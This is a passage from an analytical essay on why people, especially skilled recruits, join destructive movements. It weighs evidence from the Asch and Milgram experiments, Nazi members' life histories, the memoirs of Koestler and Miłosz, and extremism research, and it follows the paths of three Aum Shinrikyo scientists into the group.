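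In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with Festinger's papers, some of which had only recently become available, and with UFO magazines of the time. He found that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood date. A magazine had printed Laughead's letters about the prophecy, Laughead had announced a book of Martin's teachings, and the psychologists' own notes describe a vigorous attempt to win over some visiting teenagers.

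The notes also show how much the psychologists influenced the group they were studying. The group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night itself, he belittled Martin's first explanation, walked out, and told Laughead that his own faith was failing. Laughead replied that he had given up nearly everything and cut every tie, and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after that. Another observer invented a prophetic dream and faked messages from aliens.

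Afterwards the group broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and the 24 volumes of her later teachings neither describe nor defend the prediction. Festinger's accounts of how committed the group was also differ. The 1956 book reported only eight heavily committed people among the 33 who attended the meetings in Michigan, but a year later he described a group of 25 to 30 who believed completely.

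Kelly's case against the study is strongest on the interference, because it rests on the observers' own written records. His claim that belief died needs some qualification, since he accepts that members held to the new message for at least a few days, and he found no record that Laughead or his wife ever recanted. The Laugheads and Martin all went on believing in messages from aliens. They seem to have dropped the failed prediction but kept the worldview that had made it credible. Laughead's speech sounds like that of a man whose sacrifices made doubt unbearable, but he gave it to comfort a researcher who was pretending to waver.

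So the book is poor evidence that disproof strengthens belief, and studies of other groups mostly provide evidence against it. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden (1962) observed a Pentecostal group after its predicted catastrophe did not happen, and they did not see members rush to convert others. Robert Balch and colleagues (1983) found that a failed prediction left a Baha'i group smaller and less enthusiastic. Kelly adds that scholars have probably overestimated how often groups survive such failures, because groups that collapse are harder to find and study.

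### The power of one dissenter

Laughead's wife and several of his friends shared his beliefs. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch tested how much such agreement matters when the question is easy. He asked students which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. People working alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. But in the experiment, each student sat among accomplices who all gave the same wrong answer aloud on 12 of the 18 rounds. On those rounds, the students agreed with them about 37% of the time, although around a quarter never did.

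When one accomplice gave the right answer, students made only about a quarter as many errors. Breaking the group's unanimity was enough to help, since errors also fell sharply when the dissenter's answer was even further from the truth than the majority's. If the dissenter joined the majority halfway through, students began making errors again.

This gives a movement a good reason to keep doubters apart, and it suggests why leaders might want a few loyal members in every discussion. But the students were going along in public more than they were changing their minds, and they conformed less when they could write their answers privately. Likewise, a recruit who still has a home outside the group may agree in meetings without being convinced.

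Asch's main result has held up well. In *The Power of Social Influence* (2023), Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. Participants also conformed on political statements 38% of the time. Franzen and Mader found no convincing link between intelligence and conformity.

### Milgram's obedience studies

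Stanley Milgram, who had worked for Asch, wanted to know whether people would go along with something more serious than misjudging the length of a line. At Yale University in the early 1960s he recruited local men, supposedly for a study of memory. Each man acted as a "teacher" and was told to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, increasing by 15 volts each time, up to 450. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. At 150 volts he demanded to be let out, later he screamed, and finally he fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter worked through four scripted replies, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

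Milgram ran more than 20 variations, most of them with 40 people and some with 20. The figures below come from his book *Obedience to Authority* (1974):

| Variation | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, protests audible | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Teacher has to force the learner's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
| Run-down office with no visible link to Yale | 48% |
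| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | about 21% |
| An apparent fellow volunteer gives the orders | 20% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 10% |
| Someone else gives the shocks, teacher does a side task | 93% |
| Two experimenters disagree | 0% |
| Teacher chooses the voltage | 3% |

The variation between versions of Milgram's experiment matters more than the usually quoted figure, the 65% of participants who gave the highest shock. Almost nobody used the highest shocks when free to choose the level, so most participants had no wish to hurt the learner. When someone else gave the shocks and the participant only helped with the procedure, 93% continued to the end. This may be the most worrying result for skilled recruits, who often contribute to harm that someone else carries out, as when a chemist makes a poison for another person to release.

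In Milgram's obedience experiments, the shocks rose in 30 small steps, which may have produced escalating commitment. Milgram never ran a version that began with a severe shock, so we can't tell from his results how much the gradual increase contributed to obedience.

Ethical concerns kept researchers from repeating Milgram's experiment in full. In a study published in 2009, Jerry Burger stopped participants at 150 volts, because 79% of the people who went past that point in Milgram's experiment had continued to the maximum shock. Of Burger's 40 participants, 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Chance could easily account for a difference of that size. If 79% of those ready to continue had gone on to the end, full obedience would have been about 55%, but this is a projection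 that Burger did not test.

Burger also had 30 people watch another apparent participant refuse at 90 volts. As Miller notes in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)*, this did not significantly reduce obedience. The obedience rate was 63%, and with so few people the true effect could have been anywhere from a 16-point rise to a 29-point fall. Milgram found a much larger effect, but he used two dissenters, who refused later, when the learner was already protesting. A single dissenter may not weaken obedience as reliably as they weaken conformity.

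### Obedience or belief in the cause

Milgram thought his participants had entered an "agentic state", in which people see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and stop feeling responsible. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead for "engaged followership", in which participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed that his science was worthwhile. In their view, the learner's cries led participants to identify with him instead, and they stopped when they came to side with him.

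The two explanations differ most clearly on the effect of a direct order. If people simply obey, "You have no other choice" should be the most effective of the experimenter's replies. In a later analysis of his recordings, Burger found that nobody continued after hearing it. This is weaker evidence against simple obedience than it seems, because the experimenter used this reply only after the other three had failed, so only the people most determined to stop heard it.

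Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney avoided this difficulty in *Nothing by Mere Authority* (2014) by giving each participant only one kind of reply, chosen at random. In an online task, participants picked insulting words for groups that became steadily more likeable. They continued longest when told that the experiment required it and stopped soonest when told they had no choice. This is good evidence that an appeal to a shared purpose can work better than an order, although choosing an insulting word is much less serious than giving someone an electric shock.

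Milgram's variations fit both accounts. For example, fewer people obeyed when the experiment moved from Yale to a shabby office, but the move made both the experimenter look less like an authority and the science look less important. Haslam and Reicher also point to comments in Yale's archive from participants who were glad to have helped. Milgram had by then told them that the learner was unharmed and that the research was valuable, so their comments may be poor evidence of how they felt while pressing the switches. At the time, many of them sweated, trembled and begged to stop, which looks more like reluctant obedience than enthusiasm.

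Engaged followership seems the better explanation of why people listened to the experimenter at all. They weren't necessarily enthusiasts, and some may have carried on because they found it awkward to defy him. If Haslam and Reicher are broadly right, a destructive movement is dangerous more because its members have accepted its goals than because they will obey anybody.

Some participants also suspected that the shocks were fake. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020), Gina Perry and colleagues examined an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant and found that people who believed the learner was in pain were more likely to refuse. The 65% figure therefore probably overstates how many people would have knowingly hurt him.

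### From the laboratory to mass violence

Most of these sessions lasted about an hour. The participants were among strangers, had not been taught that the victim deserved it, and could go home afterwards. A movement can work on its members for years, and all their friends may belong to it, so the experiments could underestimate its influence. They could also overestimate it, because people trust a university not to let anyone be killed.

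Few researchers chose participants for their ability. Milgram did report that in his first four variations, better-educated men were more defiant, and doctors, lawyers and teachers were more defiant than engineers and scientists. The difference between professions resembles the overrepresentation of engineers among violent Islamists, but Milgram added that some of the differences he had found disappeared when he included later variations.

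Experiments on nurses tested trained people more directly. In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues had a stranger posing as a doctor telephone 22 hospital nurses and tell them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one set out to do it. Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson (1977) ran a similar experiment with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to comply. The nurses' expertise seems to have protected them when it applied to the decision and they could check that decision with someone else.

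The experiments give good support to some of the links between joining a group and harming people for it. Unanimous groups get people to say things they don't believe, and a respected authority with an apparently worthy purpose can get many ordinary people to do what looks like serious harm. The evidence that small favours and painful initiations bind people to a group is weaker. The claim that months of harmless service lead to killing rests on analogy, because no experiment has followed anyone that far. One of Milgram's variations is evidence against applying his results to people who plan an attack for weeks, since most participants stopped obeying when the experimenter left the room and gave orders by telephone.

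Historians have looked for the same processes in real massacres. In July 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion ordered his men to shoot the Jews of Józefów, in occupied Poland, but offered to excuse older men who didn't feel up to it. According to Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), only about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at once. Browning drew on Milgram and Asch, and thought the men's unwillingness to break ranks with their comrades explained more of the killing than the authority of their commander, who was visibly distressed by the order. Daniel Goldhagen, who used much of the same testimony in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), argued that the men killed because they shared a murderous hatred of Jews. Milgram's experiments can't settle that disagreement, because his participants had no reason to hate the learner.

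## What members say about why they joined

Researchers have asked Nazis, Tamil separatists and imprisoned jihadists why they joined their movements. Several people who fell for communism, or watched others do so, wrote books about it. But members may not tell the truth about their reasons, or may not know them.

### The Abel essays

Theodore Abel, a Polish-born sociologist at Columbia University, wanted to study Hitler's followers but struggled to get access to them, so in 1934 he held a competition. He offered 400 marks for the best life history by a Nazi who had joined the party before 1933, according to the Hoover Institution, which keeps his papers. Party offices and newspapers publicised the competition, and he received 683 manuscripts. About 100 later disappeared, apparently after the FBI had taken them.

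The essay writers include miners, farmers, a teacher, a pianist and a prince who worked for Goebbels, so the essays describe early Nazis in general rather than capable ones in particular.

In *Political Violence under the Swastika* (1975), the political scientist Peter Merkl coded the 581 surviving essays. For about a third of the writers, the main ideological theme was the *Volksgemeinschaft*, a national community that would end class conflict. More than a fifth were chiefly nationalists, nearly a fifth were devoted to Hitler himself, and about one in seven put antisemitism first. Merkl found some sign of antisemitism in about two-thirds of the essays.

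A ranking of the ideological themes in members' essays is weak evidence about the role of personal contact, since someone who joined because of a friend could still write mostly about the nation. Paul and Emma Bierwirth, a married couple from Frankfurt who both wrote essays, had party numbers 90,434 and 90,435, so they presumably joined together, whatever ideological reasons each had.

*»Wie ich den Weg zum Führer fand«* ("How I found my way to the Führer"), by Falter, Khachatryan and colleagues (2022), is the largest recent analysis. They criticise Merkl for having no explicit theory behind his categories and publishing no codebook, so others can't always check his results. They added accounts that early members in Hesse-Nassau had written in 1936 and 1937 for a party book of honour, then counted how often each of a long list of motives and experiences came up.

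No single motive dominated. Members most often mentioned nationalism, anti-Marxism, faith in Hitler and in the party's effectiveness, and earlier service in its paramilitary wing, the SA. Only 40% of the accounts contained antisemitic remarks. Friedrich (2023), reviewing the book in *Falter, Jürgen W. u.a.: „Wie ich den Weg zum Führer fand“*, objects that its definition of antisemitism is too narrow because it separates hatred of Jews from hatred of Marxism and the Weimar Republic, both of which the Nazis blamed on Jews. Hannah Weber, who wrote the book's chapter on antisemitism, herself says that these attitudes are hard to separate.

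The objection is strong. Merkl found antisemitism in about two-thirds of the Abel essays, and although the newer study includes other texts, differences in coding probably explain part of such a large gap. An author addressing fellow Nazis may also have seen no need to mention his antisemitism, so the 40% is best read as the share who did mention it.

Counting mentions also can't show which motive mattered most to a particular author. One essay, by a man whom Falter and colleagues call Hans Eder, mentions nearly all of the motives. He was a young naval officer when Germany lost the war in 1918, and he felt the older generation had failed. He fought the Bolsheviks in the Baltic, then grew disgusted with aristocratic nationalists who, he thought, talked about Germany but meant their own money and privileges. In Munich he came across Hitler. The combination of nationalism and socialism convinced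 him, Hitler's personality swept him away, and he joined in 1922. A coder can record lost status, doctrine, comradeship and the leader's charisma, but still not know whether Eder would have joined if any one of them had been missing.

### Writing for a prize under a dictatorship

The members wrote their life stories for a competition that the ruling party had helped to publicise, only weeks after Hitler had ordered the murder of some of his rivals within the party. *Die historisch-soziologische Erforschung der Abel-Biogramme* (roughly, "Historical and sociological research on the Abel life histories"; Schäfer, 2026) reprints a notice from a Westphalian party newspaper of 31 July 1934, which told entrants that their life stories had to follow a propaganda line. Many of the originals also contain corrections, which suggests to Schäfer that somebody checked them. The historian Thomas Childers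 thought that if the party had censored the essays, it had done a very poor job. Both could be right, since entrants who knew what the party wanted to hear would have needed little censoring.

A prize also gives entrants a reason to embellish their stories. Schäfer compared the essay of an SS officer, Fritz Junghanss, with a short CV he wrote for his application to marry. The dates matched, but the essay gives a central place to a noble communist friend and to Junghanss's own fascination with communist ideas, neither of which appears in the CV. Schäfer thinks Junghanss was probably reshaping his life into a conversion story to win the money. But an SS man who wanted permission to marry also had good reason to leave a past liking for communism out of his CV.

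The clearest evidence that the audience shaped the answers comes from the postwar tribunals that judged former Nazis. Falter's team found tribunal files for several hundred people who had written accounts in the 1930s. Men who had once boasted of their loyalty now claimed to have kept their distance, and Friedrich notes that antisemites now presented themselves as friends of the Jews. The National Interest's *New Sources Reveal Why Germans Joined Hitler’s Nazi Party* reports that the ideology former members named most often after 1945 was socialism, which was still respectable then. A man's reasons for joining in 1928 can't have changed between 1936 and 1947, so at least one of his accounts must be misleading.

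Even members who wrote honestly may have been wrong about why they joined. Schäfer looked for people with a left-wing past or left-wing parents, found 31, and expected them to explain what had changed their minds. Most of those he describes didn't. Johann Kreuzholz spent ten years in the Communist Party, read *Mein Kampf*, and realised that the Nazis offered what he had been looking for. He doesn't say which of Hitler's arguments convinced him. Alfred Kotz, an SS man whose father was a committed socialist, claimed to have been a National Socialist before the name existed. Schäfer takes this as a sign of fatalism in the Nazi worldview, in which everything had to happen as it did.

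Another possible explanation is that members sincerely misremember their earlier views. The political scientist Gregory Markus (1986) used surveys that had asked the same Americans about political issues in 1973 and 1982. When asked in 1982 to recall their earlier opinions, they gave answers closer to their current opinions than to what they had said in 1973. If Americans with nothing at stake misremember in this way, a Nazi in 1934 may have sincerely believed that he had always held Nazi views.

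People can also be wrong about the causes of a choice they made a minute ago. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12% the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

The essays are therefore much better evidence about circumstances than about causes. Other records can confirm that a man fought at the front, lost his job or left the Communist Party in a certain year. But even perfectly accurate essays would lack a comparison group. Falter and colleagues say the real problem is to explain why some people joined when others with the same social background did not. The people who stayed out of the party, including millions of nationalist veterans, never entered the competition.

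### Koestler's closed system

Arthur Koestler, a more reflective witness, had studied engineering in Vienna and was science editor of a Berlin newspaper when he joined the German Communist Party at the end of 1931. The party belonged to an international movement that counts as destructive because the ruling party in the Soviet Union shot or starved millions, though most German members took no part in that. Koestler left in 1938. His account opens *The God That Failed* (1949), in which six writers explain why communism had attracted and then repelled them.

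Arthur Koestler writes that "a faith is not acquired by reasoning", and he traces his own faith in Communism partly to guilt. As a boy he felt guilty whenever his parents, who were short of money, bought him something, and he came to dislike the rich because they could buy things without feeling guilty. The poet Stephen Spender, who belonged to the British Communist Party only briefly, describes a similar unease at living comfortably among the poor. Communist doctrine held that such guilt was justified, and following it was a way to work the guilt off.

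Guilt also made intellectuals easier to lead. Koestler recalls that in the party they had to become as much like workers as they could, and that some gave up neckties and kept their fingernails dirty. A man who has come to see his education as a symptom of his class will hesitate to use it to challenge a party official. If this happens often, such pressure works better on educated people than on others.

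Then there was the reading. When Koestler got through Marx, Engels and Lenin, everything seemed to fall into place and every problem had an answer. In later work he called such a doctrine a closed system and gave it three features:

1. It claims to explain everything.
2. It reinterprets any fact that seems to contradict it.
3. It answers critics by explaining why they would say such a thing, for example because of their class.

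He applied it to what he saw. Travelling through Ukraine during the famine of 1932–33, he saw starving people at the railway stations and accepted the explanation that they were enemies of the people and had resisted collective farming. He regarded whatever shocked him in the Soviet Union as a leftover from the past, and whatever he liked as part of the future. Such reasoning takes some ingenuity, which fits the finding that people with higher IQs think of more reasons for their own side but not more for the other side.

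The closed system better explains why Koestler stayed than why he joined, since by his own account the faith didn't come from argument. The system wasn't completely closed, either. All six contributors got out, and many foreign communists who had defended Stalin's show trials could not defend his 1939 pact with Hitler. If Koestler is right, members who know the doctrine best should keep believing longest despite bad news. Accounts by six disillusioned writers can't show whether this is true, especially since the six wrote at the start of the Cold War, when many readers wanted to hear that communism was a kind of illness.

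### Miłosz and the habit of pretending

The Polish poet Czesław Miłosz described people who conformed first and believed afterwards. He never joined the communist party, but he served Poland's communist government as a diplomat until he broke with it in Paris in 1951. *The Captive Mind* (1953) is about the writers he left behind, four of whom have a chapter each under a Greek letter. "Beta" is recognisably Tadeusz Borowski, who survived Auschwitz, wrote some of the best stories about it, became a party propagandist and killed himself at 28.

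Miłosz borrowed the word "Ketman" from a French account of Persia, where it supposedly meant hiding one's real beliefs from a hostile religious authority. The process he describes goes roughly like this:

1. The state controls publishing, so a writer who wants readers has to use the approved phrases.
2. He tells himself that they are only words, and takes some pride in fooling the authorities.
3. He has to play the part all day, even with friends, because any of them might report him.
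4. After long practice he can no longer tell which opinions are his own and which belong to the part.

Miłosz also thought that many intellectuals half wanted this to happen. They had lost their religion, their work seemed pointless to ordinary people, and the doctrine offered them certainty and a useful role. He compared the doctrine to a pill in a novel by Stanisław Witkiewicz that makes anyone who takes it serene and untroubled by metaphysical questions.

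The process starts with coercion or bribery, depending on how one looks at it, and persuasion comes only later. The essay-writing experiments on dissonance slightly support the last step. The change after five minutes of writing was small, and it could grow considerably over ten years or stop there.

There is also evidence that many people who pretended to believe never came to believe. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran argued that Eastern European regimes collapsed so suddenly in 1989 because vast numbers of people had been hiding their opposition, and stopped hiding it once they saw others do the same. Miłosz's writers may have been different, since they produced the propaganda while everybody else only had to put up with it. Private diaries would test this better than memoirs. If people who had conformed for years were still mocking the doctrine in their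 diaries, Miłosz's last step would be rarer than he thought.

### The quest for significance

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski argues that people join extremist groups largely because they want to matter, a motive he calls the quest for significance. Eder's bitterness, Koestler's guilt and the pointlessness that Miłosz's friends felt could all reflect this motive. Asahara appealed to it directly when he promised Joyu that his followers would go down in history.

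The theory has three parts. The *need* for significance becomes strong when someone has been humiliated, is afraid of being humiliated, or sees a chance of glory. The *narrative* is the claim that fighting for the cause will earn him significance. The *network* is a group of people he respects who believe the narrative and admire those who act on it. An engineer who has lost his job could recover his self-respect by retraining, coaching a football team or planting a bomb, and the need alone doesn't determine which he chooses.

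Katarzyna Jasko, Gary LaFree and Kruglanski tested this in *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism* (2017), using records of 1,496 people who had committed ideologically motivated crimes in the United States. Those who had experienced economic failure, or social failure such as rejection, were more likely to have used violence. So were those with radical friends, but not those with radical relatives.

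Unlike the Abel essays, this study has a comparison group, but everyone in that group was already an extremist. The results can therefore help explain which extremists turn violent, but not who joins. The records also come from public sources such as news reports and court papers. Reporters look much further into a killer's life than a vandal's, so they will find more divorces and sackings in the killer's life even if both men had the same number.

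Kruglanski's group also surveyed former Tamil Tigers, who had fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka and often used suicide bombers. After the army defeated them in 2009, the government put thousands of them through a rehabilitation programme that included job training and was meant partly to restore their self-respect. In *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (2018), David Webber and colleagues reported that extremism fell more among detainees who went through the full programme than among those who received very little of it. But the detainees weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. They were also answering questions about violence while in the custody of the state they had fought, which gave them even more reason not to be candid than entrants in a Nazi essay competition had.

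A second paper by Webber and colleagues, *The Road to Extremism* (2018), covered suspected members of the Philippine group Abu Sayyaf as well as former Tigers. Prisoners who felt more shame and humiliation had a greater need for certainty, and those with a greater need for certainty held more extreme views. The researchers found a similar pattern in experiments with Americans, where they could induce a loss of significance themselves. The prisoners' answers alone can't show that humiliation came before their extreme views, because being captured is humiliating. The proposed role of certainty is also hard to reconcile with the pooled surveys, in which the need for closure had little relation to radical attitudes.

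A bigger problem is that the theory can fit almost anybody. It can explain an unemployed man's joining as an attempt to regain significance and a successful surgeon's as an attempt to gain more. Researchers can test it only if they measure the need for significance before people join. The theory would be weakened if people who joined had suffered no more humiliation than similar people who didn't, or if the need didn't help predict who joined once researchers accounted for friendships. McAdam's study of Freedom Summer is a reason to take the second possibility seriously, because friendships mattered more there than commitment to the cause.

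### Identity fusion

William Swann, Ángel Gómez and their colleagues think a person's feelings about the group matter most. They call a feeling of oneness with the group identity fusion. In their simplest measure, people choose from five pictures of a small circle, representing themselves, and a large circle, representing the group. The circles are apart in the first picture, and the small one is completely inside the large one in the last. People who choose the last picture count as fused. A later questionnaire asks how far people agree with seven statements, such as "I am one with my group."

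According to the theory, fused people keep a strong sense of themselves as individuals, and feel that they make the group stronger and that an attack on it is an attack on them. In hypothetical dilemmas, Spaniards who were fused with Spain were much more likely than others to say they would die to save fellow Spaniards.

Saying so on a questionnaire carries no risk, so researchers looked for people who had risked their lives. Harvey Whitehouse, Swann and colleagues surveyed 179 Libyan revolutionaries in 2011 for *Brothers in Arms* (2014). Nearly all were fused with both their families and their battalions. When asked which one group they felt closest to, 45% of the frontline fighters chose their battalion over their family, compared with 28% of those who had only provided support.

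The anthropologist Scott Atran combined fusion with the idea of a sacred value, one that a person refuses to trade for money or comfort. He uses the term "devoted actor" for someone who is fused with a group and holds such a value. Atran, Hammad Sheikh and Gómez surveyed 260 Moroccans from two neighbourhoods that had produced jihadists. Those most willing to make sacrifices for Islamic law held it sacred and were fused with a close group of friends. For *The Devoted Actor's Will to Fight* (2017), Gómez, Atran and colleagues interviewed fighters on the front line against the Islamic State in Iraq and a few captured Islamic State members. Some put their sacred values above their families, and they cared more about the spiritual strength of each side than about its weapons. Online studies with more than 6,000 Spaniards gave similar results.

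Gómez, Atran and others later interviewed inmates of Spanish prisons and compared convicted Islamist terrorists with gang members and ordinary criminals. This comparison is better than most because all three groups were in prison for crimes. It still leaves out the terrorists' former friends who went to the same mosque but never turned to terrorism.

Fusion looks more like a result of belonging than a reason for joining. Whitehouse argues that going through something terrible together fuses people, and the Libyans had just been through a war. Fusion would then explain how committed members become willing to die, which is the last stage of the path, but explain little about how they came to the first meeting. It also occurs outside destructive groups. Plenty of people are fused with their country or their football club, and several of the fighters in these studies were risking their lives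 against the Islamic State. Something besides fusion must therefore explain the killing of civilians.

The fusion theory predicts that people who are more fused with the group at the start will later give up more for it than equally convinced people who are less fused. Testing that prediction, or the quest for significance theory, requires questioning people before they join and then seeing what they do. McAdam's application forms made something similar possible, but so few people join violent movements that studying them this way would be very hard. If one young person in 10,000 joins, a survey of 100,000 would include about ten future members, and they would have to answer honestly.

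## Case histories of scientists, officials and other skilled recruits

A case history can put events in order, and sometimes the order rules out an explanation. If a chemist gave up his studies a year before a group offered him a laboratory, the offer wasn't his reason for giving them up. Historians and journalists can also check a recruit's own story against court files, letters and the recollections of people who knew him. But a case history can't show what a recruit would have done if the movement had never reached him.

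### Three men who joined Aum

Hirose, Tsuchiya and Joyu all had good science degrees, but they came to Aum by different routes and did very different things for it.

| | Kenichi Hirose | Masami Tsuchiya | Fumihiro Joyu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Read Asahara's books in 1988 | Went to a meditation hall with a friend | Came to the yoga group in 1986 |
| Left ordinary life | 1989 | 1991 | 1987 |
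| Work for Aum | Weapons engineering, then the subway attack | Making the sarin | Running the Moscow branch, then speaking for the group |
| Afterwards | Death penalty (2018) | Death penalty (2018) | Prison for perjury and forgery; later founded his own group |

Hirose described his conversion in an account he wrote in prison for university students. He had been uneasy since high school, when he saw marked-down goods in an electronics shop and felt that everything eventually loses its value. Asahara's books addressed that unease, but Hirose dated his conversion to a night soon after he began reading them. Before he had done any of the exercises, he felt vibration and heat rise through his body, much as the books said an advanced practitioner would. From then on, Aum's worldview seemed real to him.

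This understandably impressed a physicist, because he had observed the result that the books predicted. *Syncretism in Japanese New Religions* describes the members as pragmatic people who judged their leaders on what they took to be empirical evidence. They trusted Asahara because he led the way in ascetic training and seemed to have mystical powers.

Their mistake was to treat the experiences as evidence about their teacher. If intense breathing exercises make 30% of people see lights, whoever teaches them, then seeing lights should not change a student's opinion of her teacher. Hirose had also read a description of the experience just before he had it. Lifton, a psychiatrist who had studied Chinese thought reform, interviewed ten former members for *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999). He found that some who had rejected Asahara still valued their experiences under him, so the experiences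 evidently mattered to people in their own right.

A book first attracted Hirose, but he was persuaded to join by his own bodily experiences, which he interpreted through the book. He had a career reason not to join, since he had a job waiting at NEC.

Tsuchiya had wanted for years to make sense of his religious feelings, had once planned to go to the Himalayas, and had been through a painful break-up. A friend took him to the meditation hall. In June 1990 he began skipping university, and his parents eventually confined him at home. He ran away in the summer of 1991, took refuge at an Aum centre and became a monk that September.

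These dates fit badly with the report that Tsuchiya joined Aum for its research facilities. He had stopped going to a university with good laboratories more than a year before, which suggests he wasn't looking for a better one. He came into contact with Aum through friendship and joined mostly because of a religious search. The facilities may well have helped to keep him, since Aum later gave him a laboratory that bore his religious name. His parents' attempt to stop him probably made things worse, because it left him with nowhere to go except Aum.

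Joyu joined when Asahara was still running a yoga group with only a few dozen disciples. He left Japan's space agency in 1987, soon after starting there. In such a small group, an articulate young engineer could expect to rise fast, and Joyu became one of a handful of people with the highest rank below Asahara. He had believed in the teaching, and his rank gave him a second reason to stay. He was in Moscow for much of the time that Aum was working on weapons, and came home after the subway attack to defend the group on television. Aum dropped Asahara as leader in 2000, and Joyu told the BBC afterwards that he still approved of Asahara's spiritual practices.

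When each of them joined matters a great deal. Joyu joined a yoga group, while Hirose joined a religion that was registered or about to be, and whose leaders had secretly begun to kill. By the time Tsuchiya became a monk, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *AUM SHINRIKYŌ TIMELINE*, Asahara was teaching that Armageddon was inevitable and that followers should cut their links with society. An explanation of why someone would join an apocalyptic group in 1991 does not explain why Joyu joined.

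Their religious interests were not unusual either. Shimazono's *In the Wake of Aum* places the group within a worldwide trend since the late 1970s, in which young people who doubted science and the secular state turned to meditation, strict morality and mystical experience. Most of these young people presumably harmed nobody.

### How killing became a religious duty

Aum's leaders broke the law before they had much of a doctrine about killing. Fair Observer traces the lawbreaking to late 1988, when a devotee died by accident during ascetic training and the leaders covered up the death. In February 1989 members murdered a man who knew about it and wanted to leave, and in November they murdered the Sakamoto family.

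The doctrine that justified this was *poa*. In Tibetan Buddhism the word refers to a practice for guiding a person's consciousness at death. Asahara's version went roughly like this:

1. People build up bad karma, which will give them a terrible rebirth.
2. An enlightened guru can see a person's karma and knows the best time for him to die.
3. If the guru has him killed at that time, he gets a better rebirth than he would have earned.
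4. Killing him on the guru's orders is therefore an act of kindness.

Lifton called this altruistic murder. The doctrine depends on the second step, which no follower could check, and by then most of the inner circle had accepted Asahara's insight because of their own visions. The doctrine also let a disciple who felt sorry for the victim tell himself that his pity was worldly weakness and that the victim would thank him in the next life.

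Asahara had mentioned such ideas early on, but the teaching focused increasingly on poa from 1991, after the first murders. The doctrine seems to have grown at least partly to justify what the leaders had already done, so the murders may have helped spread it as much as it helped cause them.

A humiliating election defeat made the group more extreme. In 1990 Asahara ran for parliament with 24 followers, apparently convinced that all of them would win, and every one lost. *Aum Supreme Truth (AUM)*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that the leaders then stopped trying to prevent the apocalypse and began preparing for it, made members' lives more austere, and strengthened the hierarchy. On Asahara's orders, a small team began secret work on chemical weapons.

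The best account of that team is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It draws on interviews with key members, some of them on death row, as NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes. Danzig and his co-authors found that once the top members had turned to violence, they readily brought other leaders along, and persuaded, isolated or killed those who objected. They saw no sign that anyone who had accepted killing individuals then balked at killing large numbers of people.

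They also found that Aum's hierarchy made it easy to start and fund weapons programmes, but distorted judgements of how well they were going. A scientist in Aum had to please one man, who believed in his own visions and didn't like bad news, rather than convince a grants committee. A young researcher was generously funded, but had no colleague whose job was to ask what the research was for.

Tsuchiya seems to have been proud of his position, and called himself a direct disciple of the guru. He made the poison and other people released it. When the work was similarly divided in one of Milgram's variations, so that someone else delivered the shocks, almost everyone obeyed. But Tsuchiya's behaviour after his arrest suggests more than obedience. He insulted the prosecutors in court and stayed loyal to Asahara when Aum could no longer punish or promote him. He didn't speak of wanting to make a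 lifelong apology until 2011, when the Supreme Court confirmed his death sentence. If fear or career had been his main motive, his loyalty should have faded much sooner. He may still have feared hell, though, or been unable to bear the thought that he had killed people for nothing.

Fear was the main motive for some people. In January 1994 Kotaro Ochida, a pharmacist and former Aum member, broke into one of the group's compounds with a friend, Hideaki Yasuda, to get Yasuda's mother out. Members caught them. Asahara told Yasuda that he could go home only if he killed Ochida. Yasuda killed him because he was coerced, regardless of what he thought of poa. A court later convicted Yasuda of murder but suspended his sentence.

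Hirose, by contrast, was under no immediate physical threat, although he knew what had happened to people who crossed Asahara. The novelist Haruki Murakami reconstructed his morning on the train from court testimony in *Underground* (2000). Hirose was unsettled when a schoolgirl looked towards him, and he got out and moved to another carriage. He wanted to give up, but he told himself that what he was about to do was salvation, and that he couldn't let the others down when they were all doing the same thing. He drew on both doctrine and loyalty to four other men he couldn't see.

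He gave this account while on trial for his life, and a defendant who says he sincerely believed he was saving people may hope for mercy. The court still sentenced him to death in 2000. His account of hesitating is some evidence of his honesty, because it weakens his defence by showing that he changed carriages and had time to think before going ahead.

Most members of Aum Shinrikyo did not know about the group's crimes. Hiroyuki Kano, one of the followers whom Murakami interviewed, had been sure that the group could not have hidden the Sakamoto murders for so many years. In the passage that Unseen Japan quotes, he explains that the whole organisation was too haphazard. The disorder he saw was real, so his inference was sensible, but he was wrong because a small group at the top kept the secret.

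Another follower, Shinichi Hosoi, told Murakami that he liked Aum's books because they said plainly that the world is evil, which he had always thought. Murakami wondered whether the elite recruits had joined precisely because they belonged to the elite, and compared them with the Japanese technocrats who went to build a new society in occupied Manchuria in the 1930s. However, he had interviewed only people who joined, so he could not compare them with members of the elite who did not.

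### Lawyers and historians in the Nazi security service

In Aum, a teacher led scientists to a new belief, while the university-trained officers of the Nazi security service mostly held their beliefs before it hired them.

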